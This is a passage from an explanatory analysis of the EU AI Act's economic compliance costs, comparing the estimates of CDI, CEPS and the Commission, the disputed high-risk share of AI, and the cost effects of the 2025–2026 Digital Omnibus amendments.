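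In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the German study, most would be ready only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply in August 2026. Kilian and colleagues calculated that this left firms about six months to adapt, when they needed at least 12.

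The standards are delayed partly because AI systems are hard to standardize. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that these systems behave partly at random and depend on their data, and that methods for evaluating them are immature. A standard for them therefore can't just copy the fixed tests used for other products. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, warned in *Status and challenges in the standardization of high risk requirements* (2024) that the delay was raising compliance costs. Bitkom has an interest in saying so, but the Council made the same point in its 2026 amendment.

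In 2022, Haataja and Bryson wrote that no provider should use missing standards as an excuse for neglecting documentation. They shared part of Mueller's worry about incumbents, since companies can capture the process of writing standards and use the result to keep competitors out. Kilian and colleagues later found that participation and influence in the standards committees were unbalanced. Haataja and Bryson proposed letting certification count as evidence of due diligence without making it compulsory, so that a small firm could show by other means that it had taken proper care.

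## How much AI the law covers and what it costs the economy

The cost to the whole economy depends on how much AI must comply with the law and on what compliance costs. CDI and its critics disagreed about both, but the amount of AI made the larger difference to their estimates.

### How CDI reached €31 billion

CDI's total rests on three premises:

- a projection of investment in AI in Europe from 2021 to 2025
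- an overhead of 17%, taken from the support study
- the assumption that the overhead applies to all AI

CDI did not explain the calculation clearly, so CEPS had to reconstruct it. CDI probably multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of all AI investment in those years. That estimate would have been about €182 billion, since 17% of it is €31 billion.

CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems. The support study assumed that these make up 10% of AI systems, and the Commission expected 5–15%. With a 10% share, CDI's method gives a cost of €3.1 billion over five years, even before subtracting the cost of what firms would do anyway.

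The overhead explains only part of Mueller's prediction that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. If firms kept their budgets constant and spent part of them on compliance, they would buy about 15% less AI. The rest of the fall would have to come from abandoned projects, on which firms pay no compliance costs. The two headline figures therefore overlap and can't be added together.

The years in CDI's forecast have passed, and the high-risk duties did not apply in any of them, which CDI could not have known in 2021. Some firms have spent money on preparation, but the law will not require them to comply until December 2027.

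### Listed sectors and listed uses

CDI recognised elsewhere in its report that the law mostly concerns high-risk AI. It put "about 35 percent of sectors (by value)" in this category, or €3.4 trillion of economic activity. The sectors were education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work, and critical infrastructure. Applying this 35% to CDI's total would have reduced it from €31 billion to about €11 billion.

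Even 35% is a poor measure because, as CEPS pointed out, the law lists particular uses of AI, not whole sectors. A university may use AI to plan timetables, search the library catalogue or translate its website, and none of these uses is on the list. Yet CDI's figure counts the economic value of the whole education sector, including the work of teachers who use no AI.

The sector measure also leaves out some AI that the law covers. The law lists recruitment as a high-risk use in every industry, so a hotel chain that ranks job applicants with AI has a high-risk system, even though hotels are not among CDI's sectors. CDI did include IT and scientific activities, which are not areas on the law's list. A sector's share of the economy is also weak evidence of its share of AI spending.

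The table shows how much the share matters in 2025, given projected AI investment of about €66 billion. The amounts are illustrative multiplications, not figures from either side.

| High-risk share of AI investment | Cost at 17% | After a 36% deduction for what firms would do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (CDI's total) | €11.2 billion | €7.2 billion |
| 35% (CDI's listed sectors) | €3.9 billion | €2.5 billion |
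| 15% (Commission, high) | €1.7 billion | €1.1 billion |
| 10% (support study) | €1.1 billion | €0.7 billion |
| 5% (Commission, low) | €0.6 billion | €0.4 billion |

The 10% row uses the share that Renda and colleagues assumed in their extrapolation, and the 36% is their deduction for 2025. The Commission's impact assessment gives lower figures of €100–500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for outside checks. Applying the Commission's cost of 4–5% per system to 5–15% of the same €66 billion gives €130–500 million, which roughly matches its compliance range.

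For 2025, CDI's method therefore gives a cost at least 20 times as high as the Commission's. Counting all AI instead of 5–15% of it multiplies the estimate by 7 to 20, and using a cost of 17% per system instead of 4–5% multiplies it by about four.

All these totals are probably too high, whichever share is right, because they apply a percentage to spending. This method adds as much compliance cost for the hundredth sale of a system as for the first, although the provider does most of the compliance work only once.

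### Evidence for the high-risk share

CDI returned to the dispute in December 2021 with *More Than Meets The AI*, in which Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) complained that the Commission and various academics kept repeating the 10% figure "without supporting evidence". They were right. They quoted the support study, in which Renda and colleagues wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on how the law defined high-risk AI and how firms reacted to it. If firms avoid the listed uses, the share of high-risk AI and the compliance costs both fall, but Europe loses the products.

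The best-known attempt to classify real systems came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. In 2023 it examined 106 AI systems for companies and judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be. It could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of the 106 systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, and even the low end is above the Commission's range.

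At a 17% overhead, these shares would mean costs of €2.0–6.5 billion in 2025. But appliedAI counted systems without weighting them by what firms spend on them. The systems were also not a random sample of the market, and appliedAI judged them before lawmakers had settled the text. The study is good evidence that firms could not tell which rules applied to them, but weaker evidence that the share is well above 15%.

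The uncertainty has lasted. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the most common difficulty named by small and medium-sized firms was doubt about the law's scope and which rules apply, at 30%. The document still used the 5–15% range from 2021, without new evidence for it.

A firm with no high-risk AI may thus have to pay to find that out. Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that any prudent firm would study the law whatever the risk of its products, since the Commission can add uses to the list later. They also thought the largest cost would be the new companies and tools that never appear, which no estimate of compliance costs includes. This is a fair criticism of the 2021 studies, but Barczentewicz and Mueller didn't estimate the loss either.

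### When ordinary software counts as AI

Barczentewicz and Mueller mainly argued that the draft would regulate most software. The draft treated software as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex and it produced outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for goals that people had set. The annex listed machine learning, but also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods. Almost every program uses some logic, and even linear regression is a statistical method.

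They gave five examples of software that would count as high-risk AI:

- a school's Excel macro that checks whether applicants live in its catchment area
- a recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a required licence
- a bank's search tool that helps staff find a customer's files
- a government chatbot that directs citizens to the right service
- a city's system for road pricing and traffic lights

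The school and the recruitment website are convincing examples of high-risk AI, because admission and recruitment are listed uses and the draft had no exception for trivial tools. The bank's search tool is unconvincing, since finding a file doesn't decide whether anyone gets a loan. Calling it high-risk because it belongs to a bank again confuses sectors with uses. So does calling the chatbot high-risk, as long as it only points people to a service and doesn't decide who is entitled to it. In the city's system, controlling traffic lights could affect safety, but pricing roads could not.

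If ordinary software counts as AI, €66 billion is too small a base, because forecasts of AI investment don't include spreadsheets. But the cost of compliance would not grow in proportion. A wide definition adds many harmless programs and a few high-risk ones, so the high-risk share could fall even as the number of high-risk systems rises. A school is also unlikely to spend thousands of euros making a macro compliant. It would go back to checking postcodes by hand, and its staff would lose time.

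There is also a case for covering simple software, because a rule that wrongly excludes an applicant does the same harm whether a programmer wrote it or a model learned it from data.

Lawmakers largely accepted CDI's point. The 2024 Act has no list of techniques and defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the school's macro and the licence check should fall outside the Act. The boundary is still unclear for statistical software, even in a listed use. According to its staff document, the Commission was planning an expert workshop in late 2025 to help determine whether systems that assess creditworthiness count as AI under the Act.

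### What lawmakers added and removed

Unlike the draft, the adopted law exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares a task that a person then carries out. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants normally remains high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) confirms that they must record their reasons before selling the system and register it in the EU database, and that the authorities can ask for the assessment.

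Nobody has measured how many systems the exemption removes. The European Commission assumed at most 20%. Removing 20% would reduce a 10% share to 8% and the 2025 cost in the table from €1.1 billion to €0.9 billion.

Other changes increased the cost. The adopted law keeps the fundamental-rights assessment by deployers that Haataja and Bryson had warned against in 2023, but requires it of fewer organisations. It applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A hotel chain that uses AI to rank job applicants is exempt. Since 2026, deployers can also reuse parts of the assessment they already make under data protection law, and the Commission's AI Office must give them a template. The burden is well below what Haataja and Bryson feared, but neither 2021 study included its cost.

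Lawmakers also added duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated in 2023 that compliance would add 0.07–1.34% to the cost of building a model. For a model that costs €100 million, this is €70,000 to €1.34 million.

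That share is small compared with the 17% or even the 4–5% for high-risk systems, because documents and tests cost little next to the computing power needed to train a large model. The duties may also save money for firms that build high-risk systems on someone else's model, since these firms need information from the developer. The European Parliament and Council now oblige suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide.

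The most widespread new cost came from a duty that had little to do with risk. From February 2025, every provider and deployer had to make sure its staff knew enough about AI. The European Commission put the extra cost at up to €1,000 a year for an average company. With about 222,750 companies using AI, the total is up to €223 million a year, which is within the €100–500 million the Commission had estimated for all the duties of high-risk providers. This supports the reasoning behind Haataja and Bryson's warning, because it shows that a duty with a small cost per company becomes expensive in total when it applies to nearly everyone.

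### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed to simplify the Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the part on AI on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. Its main effect is delay:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
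| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reason was that standards and national authorities arrived late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

The delay saves some providers more than 16 months of costs. Under the amending regulation, a system already on the market before the new date has to comply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies until then. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company with a finished product therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and change it as little as possible.

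The amendment also narrows the high-risk category for products. An AI component that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The amendment also moves machinery from the Act's main rules to its own safety law. The cost remains because the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The manufacturer that gave up its AI camera for safety barriers would probably still face such requirements, but under a law it already knows.

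Small and medium-sized firms (SMEs) can meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the original Act gave only to firms with fewer than ten staff. The Commission still has to specify which parts. Firms that are part of a larger group don't qualify. Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category, can now use the simplified form for technical documents and have the lower ceiling on fines that SMEs already had.

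In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had mainly gained time. This criticism is fair for a recruitment software provider with 300 employees, whose duties have barely changed, but too harsh for smaller providers if the simpler quality management turns out to be substantially cheaper.

### The savings the Commission calculated

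The European Commission (2025) advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure is for the whole package, including the rules on data and cybersecurity. For the AI part, the staff document gives €297–433 million a year:

| Change | Calculation | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Firms no longer have to train staff | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
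| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × a quarter of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |
| Central supervision of some systems | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

The largest projected saving, €223 million, came from the Commission's proposal to drop the training duty for firms and have governments encourage training instead. Parliament and the Council kept a duty on firms, who must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. This removes the basis for most of the saving, though some may remain because firms no longer have to guess what level is sufficient. Lawmakers also kept the registration requirement for exempt systems and only shortened the form.

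The saving from the delay depends on a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. The survey asked how much more compliance would cost without standards. Of those who answered, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% an increase of 50–80%, and 27% an increase of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Taking 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the next two, and zero for the companies that gave no figure produces the Commission's average of 34%. Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to 57% and the saving to €113–340 million. The percentages imply that at most 18 companies gave a figure.

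Commission staff then applied the 34% to the cost estimate from 2021, although they wrote in the same document that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses. The Delors Centre, a think tank at the Hertie School, where Bryson teaches, called the savings estimates for the package "overly simplistic and one-sided". The AI estimate is one-sided because Commission staff acknowledged that a later start could delay the protection of fundamental rights, but did not put a value on that delay to weigh against the savings.

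They also gave no figure for simpler quality management, which could matter most to a small provider. They estimated that about 7,000 more firms would qualify for it. A firm of 50 people would pay at least €60,000 to set up a quality management system. If the simpler version cut even a tenth from that minimum, these 7,000 firms would together save €42 million.
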